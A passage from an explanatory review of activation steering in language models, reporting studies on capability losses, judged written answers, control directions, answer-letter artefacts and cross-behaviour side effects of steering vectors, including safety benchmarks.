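Under the three-point limit, 12 of 14 edits survived on Qwen2.5 but only eight of 14 on Mistral. The limiting benchmark was often MMLU on Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag on the other three models, so checking MMLU alone would have missed many of the tightest constraints. Raj chose each layer without looking at capability, so another layer might have given a similar gain with less damage, and these results may understate what CAA can achieve.

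### Losses on tests the limit did not cover

Raj then took the edits chosen under the three-point limit and tested them on two benchmarks not used in the selection. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63% on average. Accuracy on the mathematics problems of GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected benchmarks.

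The GSM8K figure is imprecise because the test used only 64 questions. For example, if steering turned eight right answers wrong and two wrong answers right, accuracy would fall by 9.4 points, but the confidence interval for the change would run from about −19 points to zero. Only 14 of the 56 combinations had an interval entirely below zero, and the other 42 results are inconclusive. Because all the combinations used the same 64 questions, averaging over them reduces the error less than it would with fresh questions each time. Still, stronger edits tended to lose more accuracy (rank correlation 0.57) and to raise perplexity more (0.82), which would be unlikely if the losses were only noise.

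One likely reason for the difference between benchmarks is the number of steered tokens. A model answers an MMLU question with a single letter, but a GSM8K solution may run to hundreds of tokens, and one wrong token can spoil the result. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) found that steering so few tokens can make MMLU useless as a safety check. When they added their vector only at the last token, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried, because each question received only one edit. Adding it at every position cut accuracy from 80% to 36%. They switched to 200 GSM8K problems, where the model is steered throughout its solution.

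### From multiple choice to written answers

Raj also had the steered models write answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, again with the edits chosen under the three-point limit. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how much of the behaviour it showed.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | Unsteered | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
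| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behavior that changed as intended both when its vector was added and when it was subtracted. Subtracting the hallucination vector, as a developer would to make a model more accurate, slightly increased hallucination. The same edit had improved three of the four models on two-option TruthfulQA questions, so a developer who looked only at those results would have concluded that it worked.

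Steering also kept some written answers from ending, a failure that one-letter answers can't show. When Raj subtracted Llama 3.1's refusal vector, seven of 24 answers were unfinished after 4,096 tokens. Adding its hallucination vector had the same effect on five of 24. Both edits had met the three-point limit during selection. Raj removed the prompts with unfinished answers before scoring, so the averages leave out the worst outputs. Nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

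In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked their three judge models against people on 180 answers and found close agreement (correlation 0.93). They applied the published CAA vectors to Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The refusal vector strongly raised the preference for refusing on multiple-choice questions but had no clear effect on written answers, where the score changed by −0.13 out of 10. The sycophancy vector did nothing useful on multiple-choice questions but raised the written score by 1.11.

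### Why output collapses at high strength

The damage doesn't always build up gradually. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived the reason in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, using a simplified model where each token belongs to a single concept. In this model, steering with a difference of means multiplies each token's probability by *e* to the power αM, where α is the steering strength, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. M is large if the token is much more likely after texts that show the concept than after texts that don't.

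Suppose a wedding vector has M = 3 for "bride", 2 for "ring" and 0 for "the", and that these are the only three tokens:

| Strength | "bride" | "ring" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 66% |
| 2 | 56% | 30% | 13% |
| 3 | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| 4 | 93% | 7% | under 1% |

"Ring" is a wedding word, but its probability peaks and then falls because "bride" has a higher M. At very high strengths the model would write only "bride", which resembles the repetition in earlier experiments. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in their model nearly every token has a single peak like this, and that off-target tokens peak at lower strengths than on-target ones. There is therefore a useful range of strengths where the concept is prominent but the vocabulary has not yet collapsed. The peaks depend on the prompt, so a strength that suits one prompt may be too high for another.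 They found the predicted patterns in tests on eleven language models.

Bhandari and Wade measured the range of useful strengths for steering the length of a model's reasoning. Within the ranges below, nearly every answer ended normally. Their steering vectors have norm 1, so dividing the strength by the typical norm of the residual stream gives the relative size of the edit.

| Model | Safe strengths | Typical stream length | Largest safe edit relative to the stream |
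|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | −40 to 40 | 267 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | −4 to 4 | 10.4 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −200 to 200 | 403 | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6 to 8 | 9.4 | 64% down, 85% up |

The relative sizes still differ more than fivefold, so a developer can't reuse one model's safe setting on another, even after correcting for scale.

Steering towards longer reasoning worked gradually at first, with Qwen's median answer growing from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose to 40. Beyond the safe range, answers grew towards the 2,048-token cap, and at still higher strengths none ended properly. Steering towards shorter reasoning had almost no gradual phase. It cut the models' reasoning by 12 to 30% at best, and the next step up in strength produced empty answers.

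A single measurement near such a cliff can be misleading. Bhandari and Wade compared GSM8K losses at a matched effect on length. The average loss was 8 points where fewer than 5% of answers failed to end properly, and 53 points where at least 30% did. In a separate test that steered sentiment, the loss at full numerical precision was only 2 to 5 points. However, their procedure could not have reported a loss above 10 points, because it rejected operating points that exceeded that limit.

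### Steering with sparse-autoencoder features

Capability loss also affects steering with sparse autoencoders, a newer way of choosing directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes these features as linear probes without known labels. To steer, a researcher works out what a feature stands for and sets it to a chosen value.

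*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that automatically picks features from a request such as "be funny". The study tried 14 such requests while Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini scored behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | MMLU accuracy (%) |
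|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 |
| 8B, request in the prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2 |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9 |
| 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
| 70B, request in the prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9 |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0 |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than the prompt did, but it lowered accuracy by 18 points on the smaller model and 12 points on the larger one. On the 8B model, combining Auto Steer with the prompt produced more of the target behaviour and higher accuracy than Auto Steer alone, so the tool's default setting did not give the best available balance between behaviour change and accuracy.

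Scores varied widely between requests, which the averages do not show. With Auto Steer set to "concise", the 8B model still scored 60.8%. With "humorous" it scored 32.2%, and with "educational" 24.7%, about the level of guessing. Some of this loss may come from formatting errors, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model left out the tag that marked its final choice. But they found that responses without the tag were usually incoherent, so a user would still have received a poor answer.

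They tested only the strength that Goodfire recommends, so their results show what a customer would have got by default. Raj's results with CAA suggest that weaker settings are worth testing, since most combinations there had a strength that kept measured losses on the protected benchmarks within a few points.

Larger models can also lose capability when steered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three steering methods on Llama 3.3 70B. One of them, StTP, lost about 16 points on MMLU when steering for honesty but only 4 when steering for compassion. The larger loss occurred because the honesty edit treated neutral text as dishonest and corrected it. Another method, StMP, stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model throughout.

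### Control directions

These tests measure the price of an on-target gain, but a gain on a sycophancy test might have little to do with sycophancy. Any disturbance of similar size might produce it. Researchers check for this by replacing the steering vector with control directions that should not contain the concept. Raj compared each of the 109 frozen edits with 20 controls of each of these kinds:

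- Norm-matched controls are random vectors of the same length as the steering vector.
- Label-shuffled controls use the same example pairs, but a coin flip for each pair decides whether to swap its positive and negative labels. Raj then rescales the resulting vector to the original length.
- KL-matched controls are random directions at a strength that gives about the same off-target KL divergence as the real edit, measured on prompts about the six other behaviours.

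The KL-matched controls are needed because vectors of equal length can disturb a model's output by very different amounts.

The real vectors had an average gain of 0.124.

| Control | Average gain | Edits where the real vector beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| KL-matched | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

These results rule out the idea that CAA works merely by disturbing the model. But the near-zero averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because a random or label-shuffled vector is as likely to point one way as the opposite way. If one control raises sycophancy by 0.1 and its opposite lowers it by 0.1, they average zero even though both effects are large. In the last column, which avoids this problem, the label-shuffled controls came much closer to the real vectors. With only 20 controls of each kind,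 the 97.5th percentile lies between the two largest values, so Raj treats these counts as descriptive and not as a formal test.

### When the control contains the concept

The SteerCheck audit by Luo and colleagues explains why label-shuffled controls are so hard to beat. Take four pairs whose activation differences are (3, 1), (3, −1), (3, 2) and (3, −2). Their mean is (3, 0), so the steering vector points along the first coordinate. Swapping the labels of the third pair turns its difference into (−3, −2), and the mean becomes (1.5, −1). This vector is shorter, but after rescaling to the original length it points mostly the same way as the real one, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.)

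More pairs don't solve the problem. With many pairs, the swaps cancel most of the concept, but they also cancel most of everything else, and rescaling restores the length. Luo and colleagues show that the typical size of the remaining similarity is about

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the activation difference of pair i, u the steering vector scaled to length 1, and rms the square root of the average square. If every pair differs mainly along the steering vector, A is close to 1 and the controls will be full of the concept. In the example above, A is 3/3.39, or 0.88.

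Their main test used a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, with 320 controls of each kind, all at the same off-target KL divergence. They call the label-shuffled controls "sign-randomized". Another set of controls used random directions within the eight dimensions in which the model's activations vary most.

| Control | Spread of cosine similarity with the real vector | Share with a similarity of at least 0.5 | Controls with a larger average effect |
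|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Random within the eight main dimensions | 0.34 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomized | 0.58 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

To pass, the real vector had to beat all three sets at a corrected significance level of 0.01, both on average and on the questions where it worked worst. On average, it beat the first two sets but not the sign-randomized controls (p = 0.016). On the worst questions, it beat none of the sets. The vector therefore failed the test.

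The vector may still be related to sycophancy, because the four controls that outdid it were close copies of it, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93. Luo and colleagues also don't know how often the worst-question test would detect a real effect. Vectors for switching from English to French did pass the test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but even those passes are sensitive to small violations of the statistical assumptions.

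Purely random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, so general disturbance accounts for part of this gain, unlike in Raj's experiments. Controls with a similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.5 produced 85%. Many quite different directions therefore produce much of the same effect, so a large gain doesn't show that a researcher has found *the* direction for a concept.

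### Correcting users or opposing them

A mirrored test gives more direct evidence about what the vector controls. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user states the fact correctly and one in which the user gets it wrong. A vector that makes a model truthful and one that makes it contrary should both improve its responses when the user is wrong, but only the contrary one should worsen them when the user is right.

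They tested two models and scored the answers in two ways. In all four cases, steering raised the score for the true answer when the user was wrong, which is the result papers on sycophancy normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered the score for the true answer when the user was right. That pattern fits a tendency to disagree better than it fits truthfulness. In the remaining case, on Qwen3-14B, the scores improved, but accuracy when the user was wrong fell from 79.7% to 78.1%.

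Steered DeepSeek looked contrary when Luo and colleagues scored its probabilities, but truthful when three people rated its short written replies to the same prompts. Steering raised the share of its replies that stated the correct fact by 17 points when the user was wrong, and did not lower it when the user was right. On Qwen, the gain was under 2 points and not significant. The ratings are closer to what users would experience, but they cover 64 facts and replies of at most 64 tokens.

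### Vectors that follow answer letters

On multiple-choice tests, the vector may also encode the answer letters. Gao and colleagues tested this with descriptions of social behaviour that a model had to classify as taboo, normal or expected. When they made their vectors, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. A vector for moving from taboo to expected raised the score of C relative to A, but it could have done so either by changing how the model classified the behaviour or by making the letter C more likely whatever it stood for.

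To separate these explanations, they kept the vectors fixed and changed what the letters meant. For example, A might now stand for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A vector that follows meaning should then raise A relative to B, while one that follows letters should still raise C relative to A. The table shows average changes in log-probability over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

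| Meaning of A / B / C | Change if the vector follows letters | Change if it follows meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The two explanations predict the same result under the original lettering, so someone running an ordinary evaluation would find a gain of 4.63 and attribute it to the concept. Over the five new letterings, the change averaged 3.39 when measured by letter but only 0.29 when measured by meaning. An edit in the style of inference-time intervention also produced a larger change by letter than by meaning in the only three models where it worked.

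Gao and colleagues found the few directions in activation space that most affect the choice between A, B and C. The part of the CAA vectors along those directions made up 15.4% of their squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produced 1.0%. The effect on meaning stayed small even when they deleted that part.

The finding does not hold for every model, task or layer. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, the effect followed letters in three models and meaning in Qwen2.5. On a set of simple moral judgements, the average effect followed meaning however the answers were lettered. Halfway through the models, vectors of the same length followed meaning slightly more than letters, and they followed letters more only in later layers. Raj steered three of the four models at about 35 to 52% of their depth, where letter-following is less likely.

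The published CAA vectors for hallucination and refusal also kept 94 to 110% of their effect when Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, so those vectors do not simply favour a letter. But the refusal vector had failed to increase refusal in written answers, so passing the swap test doesn't guarantee that a vector changes what a model writes.

Building the vector under all six letterings and averaging the results partly fixes this problem. Averaging reduced letter-following in every model and left only Mistral with a slight preference for letters. It cut the gain under the original lettering from 4.62 to 1.26 but raised the gain from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models answered with the label words themselves, so a developer who used only the original test would pick the worse vector.

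Even a vector with no bias towards letters may strengthen whatever answer the model already prefers. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports this for Gemma 3 4B on tests of social bias and safety. A fixed vector built to favour correct answers did so when the model already gave them more probability, but favoured the wrong answer when that had started ahead. On a benchmark where the model is usually right, such a vector would raise the average probability of correct answers while making the model more confident in its mistakes.

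## Measurements of how steering one behaviour changes others

Capability benchmarks cover only part of what a steering vector can change. A model may keep its MMLU score and still become blunter, more cautious or more likely to agree with the user. To find such changes, researchers have to steer one behaviour, score many others, and repeat this for each behaviour.

### The cross-effect matrix

In August 2026, Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour changes others, using 67 behaviours in three models (Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B). The behaviours range from empathy and humour to secure coding and the detection of harmful intent. Each steering vector was a difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts. On each Gemma model, 52 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, and on Qwen 47 did. The study counts only these behaviours as steered,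 but it keeps all 67 as behaviours that steering might change.

The results form what they call a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. They filled each row in five steps:

1. Find the widest range of strengths at which the text does not degenerate. Its perplexity under the unsteered model may rise by at most 20%, and it must not become too repetitive.
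2. Pick five evenly spaced strengths in that range. At each one, have the model write four answers to each of 96 prompts, which include vague requests, coding problems, angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions.
3. Have a judge model, Gemma 4 31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, in nearly all cases from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt and behaviour, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength rises, and average the slopes over the prompts.
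5. Multiply the average slope by the width of the range.

The slope for one prompt is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the steering strength, ᾱ the average strength and s the judge's score. Suppose the steered behaviour is initiative, the measured one is punchiness, and the judge gives these average scores on one prompt (all numbers here are invented):

| Strength | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
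|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punchiness | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

The strengths average zero, so the slope is (−5.8 − 2.8 + 0 + 2.4 + 4.2) / 10 = −0.20. If two other prompts have slopes of −0.10 and 0, the average slope is −0.10. The strengths span 4 units, so the reported effect is −0.40, which means answers become 0.4 points less punchy between the strongest negative setting and the strongest positive one.

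A significance test then compares the average slope with its variation between prompts. The three slopes average −0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives t = −0.10 / (0.1/√3) = −1.7, which is not statistically significant. If 96 prompts had the same average and standard deviation, t would be −9.8. The full procedure used about 128,000 steered answers per model.

### How many behaviours move, and how far

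Steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, depending on the model, after a correction meant to keep false alarms below 5% of the significant results. This is an average of 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour, but the number varied widely between behaviours. On Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

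The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, measured from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive. Steering in one direction from the unsteered model would produce roughly half that change, or little more than a tenth of a point. Most side effects are therefore small, but on the two larger models, more than a fifth of the significant effects exceeded half a point. The largest on Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when a vector for clearly explaining policies made the model show more initiative.

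A random direction moved the scores by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This check was small and used a single random seed, but the gap is wide enough to rule out general disturbance as the main cause.

The share of significant pairs depends on the size of the experiment. This one could detect changes of about 0.10 to 0.12 points, and more prompts would have made some of the remaining pairs significant too. The effect sizes are more informative than the count, but the matrix scales them by the range of steering strengths rather than by the on-target gain. Dividing each entry by the self-effect in the same row would show how much a behaviour shifts for each point of intended change.

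Many of these effects are harmless, as when a vector for initiative makes a model give more examples. Some pairs of behaviours, such as thorough and minimal answers, are nearly opposites by definition and could have inflated the count. To check, Ong and colleagues identified pairs that almost never score high together in unsteered text. These pairs made up 12 to 17% of the significant effects between steerable behaviours, about the same as their share of all pairs.

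The judge is a weaker point. Two judge models agreed closely, but the comparison with human ratings was limited. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 important behaviours, starting from drafts by a language model. The correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours, including empathy and harmful-intent detection, reached the researchers' pass mark of 0.70. For most of the other behaviours, the matrix reports a judge model's scores, which might differ from a human reader's.

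### A few shared patterns

The side effects are far from independent, as a single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. This pattern is a shift between terse, punchy answers and more elaborate ones with more initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation.

A pattern of this kind needs only one number for each row and one for each column. Suppose a vector for initiative has an elaboration value of 0.8, and the values for response to elaboration are 1.0 for example-giving and −0.7 for punchiness. The vector's predicted effects are then 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8 on example-giving and 0.8 × −0.7 = −0.56 on punchiness. These matrices contain fewer than five such patterns by a standard measure, compared with 23 to 26 after Ong and colleagues shuffled the entries.

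The main pattern remained after the researchers removed the judge's usual response to answer length from the scores, and a model based on length explained only 11 to 19% of the variance. The pattern is therefore probably not just the result of the judge giving longer answers higher scores on everything. In unsteered text, the largest pattern in the same 67 scores explained no more than 10% of the variance, so steering seems to create the pattern, or at least to strengthen it greatly. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) offers an explanation: different categories of behaviour share sets of directions in activation space, so an intervention on one category can affect another.

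A developer could use this by first checking whether a vector makes answers more or less elaborate. That check would not be enough, because when Ong and colleagues subtracted the main pattern, roughly half of the significant effects stayed mostly intact. Safety behaviours in particular hardly followed that pattern on the Gemma models, though they largely did on Qwen. A vector that doesn't change the length or style of answers could therefore still change how a Gemma model handles a risky request.

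### What cosine similarity can predict

Generating 128,000 answers for every new model takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for shortcuts, such as comparing steering vectors. If the vectors for two behaviours point in similar directions, steering towards one should also increase the other.

Steering one behaviour can increase a second, while steering the second decreases the first. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each behaviour significantly changed the other, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this, and the signs were consistent when random halves of the prompts were measured separately. Cosine similarity, like any symmetric measure, has the same value whichever vector is steered, so it predicts the same sign in both directions and must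 get one of them wrong for these pairs.

If the two effects in a fifth of pairs have opposite signs, a symmetric measure must get the sign of a tenth of the individual effects wrong, but could in principle get the rest right. Cosine similarity did much worse than that at predicting size and sign together. On behaviours held out from the fit, it explained 6% of the variance on Gemma 3 4B, 1% on Gemma 3 12B and 19% on Qwen. Versions that first adjusted for how activations normally vary explained 22% and 23% on the Gemma models but did worse than plain cosine on Qwen, so a developer would have to measure the side effects first to know which version to use.

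Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation in any of the three models between a new vector's similarity to the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusal. Some researchers treat a low similarity as a sign of safety.

Raj found a compatible result using contrastive activation addition and multiple-choice questions instead of judged answers. The experiment made 1,176 measurements, covering all 42 ordered pairs of seven behaviours at seven depths in four models. Every added vector had 20% of the residual stream's typical length. The rank correlation between cosine similarity and the effect on the other behaviour was 0.29 overall and positive in each model. When Raj compared only absolute values, the correlation fell to 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

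Similarity therefore weakly predicts the direction of a side effect and barely predicts its size. Size depended more on depth. The average effect on other behaviours was about 0.036 in probability at 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other six depths. This is a problem for users because 42% lies within the range of layers where Raj found steering most effective in three of the four models.

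### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues replaced the single comparison of two vectors with a calculation that treats the steered and the measured behaviour differently:

predicted effect = (W v) · r

Here v is the steering vector for the steered behaviour, and r is a linear probe that detects the measured behaviour four to five layers later. W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the earlier layer changes the later one. The researchers fitted W and the probes to 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

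An invented two-coordinate example shows how this can reproduce the thoroughness case. Suppose W turns any change (x, y) into (x, 0.5x + y), the thoroughness probe is (1, −0.6), and the uncertainty probe is (−0.2, 0.8).

| Steered behaviour | Vector v | After W | Effect on thoroughness | Effect on disclosing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −0.6 | 0.8 |

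Each vector raises its own behaviour, but their effects on each other's behaviour have opposite signs. The two vectors are perpendicular, so a prediction based on cosine similarity would be zero in both directions. Omitting W would change the predicted effect of thoroughness on disclosing uncertainty from 0.2 to −0.2.

To test the method, Ong and colleagues predicted the side effects of steering each behaviour without using any of that behaviour's measured side effects. They scored the forecasts by how often the direction was right among the tenth of effects predicted to be largest, and by the rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of a newly steered behaviour.

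| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Right direction, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Rank correlation, forecast without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation, copying the most similar behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
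| Highest correlation that measurement noise allows | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The paper's headline comparison is between the forecast's 68 to 78% accuracy and that of a baseline that always predicts the more common direction, which was right 50 to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity is a harder baseline to beat. In a matched comparison, the forecast predicted direction only 1 to 4 points better than cosine similarity, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This agrees with Raj's finding that similarity carries some information about direction. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking a set of side effects, and it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

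Its correlations are still far below the ceiling, and they cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, they fell to between 0.22 and 0.30. Most of the error came from the probes. Using the real change in activations instead of the estimate from W clearly improved the ranking only on Gemma 3 12B.

Copying the side effects of the most similar vector already tested predicted a new vector's side effects better than any forecast did. Similar vectors thus tend to have similar effects on *other* behaviours, even though their similarity does little to predict their effects on each other. Copying requires researchers to first build the matrix of measured effects for that model.

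The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour is measured, because some behaviours respond to almost any vector. If a developer can check only five behaviours, choosing the five that earlier vectors changed most would find a large side effect 42 to 54% of the time, compared with 25 to 34% for the forecast's top five. The forecast flagged only about a fifth of the large effects, though it got the direction right at least 90% of the time when it did. It can help a developer decide what to test, but the absence of a flag is not evidence that a vector has no large side effects.

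### SteeringSafety

The behaviours in the cross-effect matrix mostly concern style and helpfulness. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on safety and uses existing benchmarks, many of which have answer keys. The final version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers nine "perspectives" and 18 datasets.

| Perspective | What the datasets test |
|---|---|
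| Refusal | Whether the model declines harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Agreement with toxic statements about groups |
| Implicit bias | Stereotyped answers to questions about people |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Answers that conflict with a supplied text |
| Extrinsic hallucination | False answers to questions based on Wikipedia |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, brand bias, claims to human traits, attempts to prolong a chat |
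| Reasoning | Expert-level science, simpler science, questions on long documents |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, quietly altering a user's opinion when rewording it |
| Normative judgment | Everyday moral dilemmas, political views |

The study steered the first five perspectives and measured changes in all the others. It aimed to reduce bias, hallucination and, as a test of robustness, refusal. The models were Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Of the five steering methods, contrastive activation addition (CAA), PCA and LAT add a vector. PCA uses the direction in which the example activations vary most, and LAT uses a related direction at several layers. The other two, DIM and ACE, start from a difference of means but make a different kind of edit, so their results are less directly relevant to activation addition.

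Siu and colleagues summarise each edit with two numbers:

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets

entanglement = √( average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets )

Here y is the score before steering and y′ the score after it, both between 0 and 1. If steering raises the target score from 0.60 to 0.70, it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.25. If the scores on three other datasets change by 0, 3 and −12 points, the average squared change is (0 + 9 + 144) / 3 = 51, and entanglement is √51, or 7.1 points. Squaring gives the 12-point loss most of the weight. It also makes gains and losses count equally, so entanglement measures all off-target effects, not just damage.

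Dividing effectiveness by entanglement gives 0.25 / 0.071 = 3.5 in this example. The table shows this ratio for each target, model and method. A negative ratio means steering moved the target behaviour in the wrong direction.

| Target | Model | CAA | PCA | LAT | DIM | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | Gemma | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 | – | 5.96 |
| Less refusal | Llama | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 | 6.70 | 7.91 |
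| Less refusal | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 4.62 | 9.68 |
| Less hallucination | Gemma | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 | −0.66 | −0.96 |
| Less hallucination | Llama | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Less hallucination | Qwen | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| Less bias | Gemma | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 | 5.22 | 2.00 |
| Less bias | Llama | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 | 5.61 | 4.19 |
| Less bias | Qwen | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 | 6.88 | 2.15 |

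CAA looks poor here because its ratio is below 1 in eight of nine cases. Hallucination was a bad target for every method. Only two of its 15 ratios exceed 1, and four of the five methods had a negative ratio on Gemma.

The ratios need careful reading because effectiveness is a share of the remaining gap, while entanglement is in raw points. A rise from 0.90 to 0.925 also closes a quarter of the gap, so with the same entanglement, this 2.5-point gain would give the same ratio as the 10-point gain in the example. The models already scored well on bias, which inflates the ratios for that target. LAT's ratio of 7.05 on Gemma came from a weak edit with few side effects, since its effectiveness was below 20% and its entanglement must therefore have been under 3 points.

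The choice of strength is a further problem for the methods that add a vector. Siu and colleagues scaled each direction to length 1 and tried whole-number strengths from −3 to 3. Based on Bhandari and Wade's measurements, a vector of length 3 is about a third as long as the residual stream vector in Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 1% as long in Qwen2.5 7B. CAA may have done badly on Qwen just because the edit was too small. Each ratio also describes only one setting, chosen for the best result on the target behaviour.

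### Where the safety side effects fall

Reasoning was the most stable perspective in *SteeringSafety*, with an average entanglement below 2 points whichever behaviour was steered. Social behaviours and normative judgment changed most, by more than 10 points on Llama and about 5 on the other two models. In the worst case, a score for social behaviour fell by 76%.

The result for reasoning is narrow because the models had to answer at once, in at most 64 tokens, and the main reasoning scores came from multiple-choice questions. Such tests can miss damage to longer solutions, as the losses Raj reported on written mathematics suggest. Siu and colleagues also discarded any edit whose KL divergence on ordinary prompts exceeded 0.1. When they dropped this limit, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

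Side effects varied widely between models. Steering against refusal made social behaviours worse on all of them, but its effect on moral judgments and explicit bias ranged from severe on Llama to negligible on Qwen. Vectors meant to reduce one kind of hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Across the experiments, the political shifts ranged from 28% leftwards to 25% rightwards. Developers might not think to test political views after an edit for factual accuracy, and those who tested only one of these two models would have been wrong about the other.

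Side effects also depend on how the steering vector is computed. On Llama, both CAA and PCA improved accuracy on the Wikipedia questions by about half, but PCA made the model more faithful to supplied texts while CAA made it less so. A cross-effect matrix therefore applies to one method on one model, and a developer who changes either would have to measure again. Results were more consistent within a single model family. In Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, social behaviours were always the most sensitive to steering against refusal.

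Siu and colleagues also tried applying an edit only to prompts that resembled its intended targets. For refusal and hallucination, this kept most or all of the effect with much less entanglement than unrestricted steering. It worked less well for bias, because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary prompts and the edit was applied when it shouldn't have been.

### Two studies of social bias

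Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) found similar unexpected effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that is now outdated. The researchers steered with 29 sparse-autoencoder features related to social bias and politics, and ran the same tests on each. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly stable at steering strengths from −5 to 5 and dropped sharply outside that range.

Side effects appeared well inside that range. As the strength rose from −5 to 5, a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the age-bias score by 13%, more than the 10% rise in the gender-bias score. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature for concerns about immigration changed that share by only 3.9 points.

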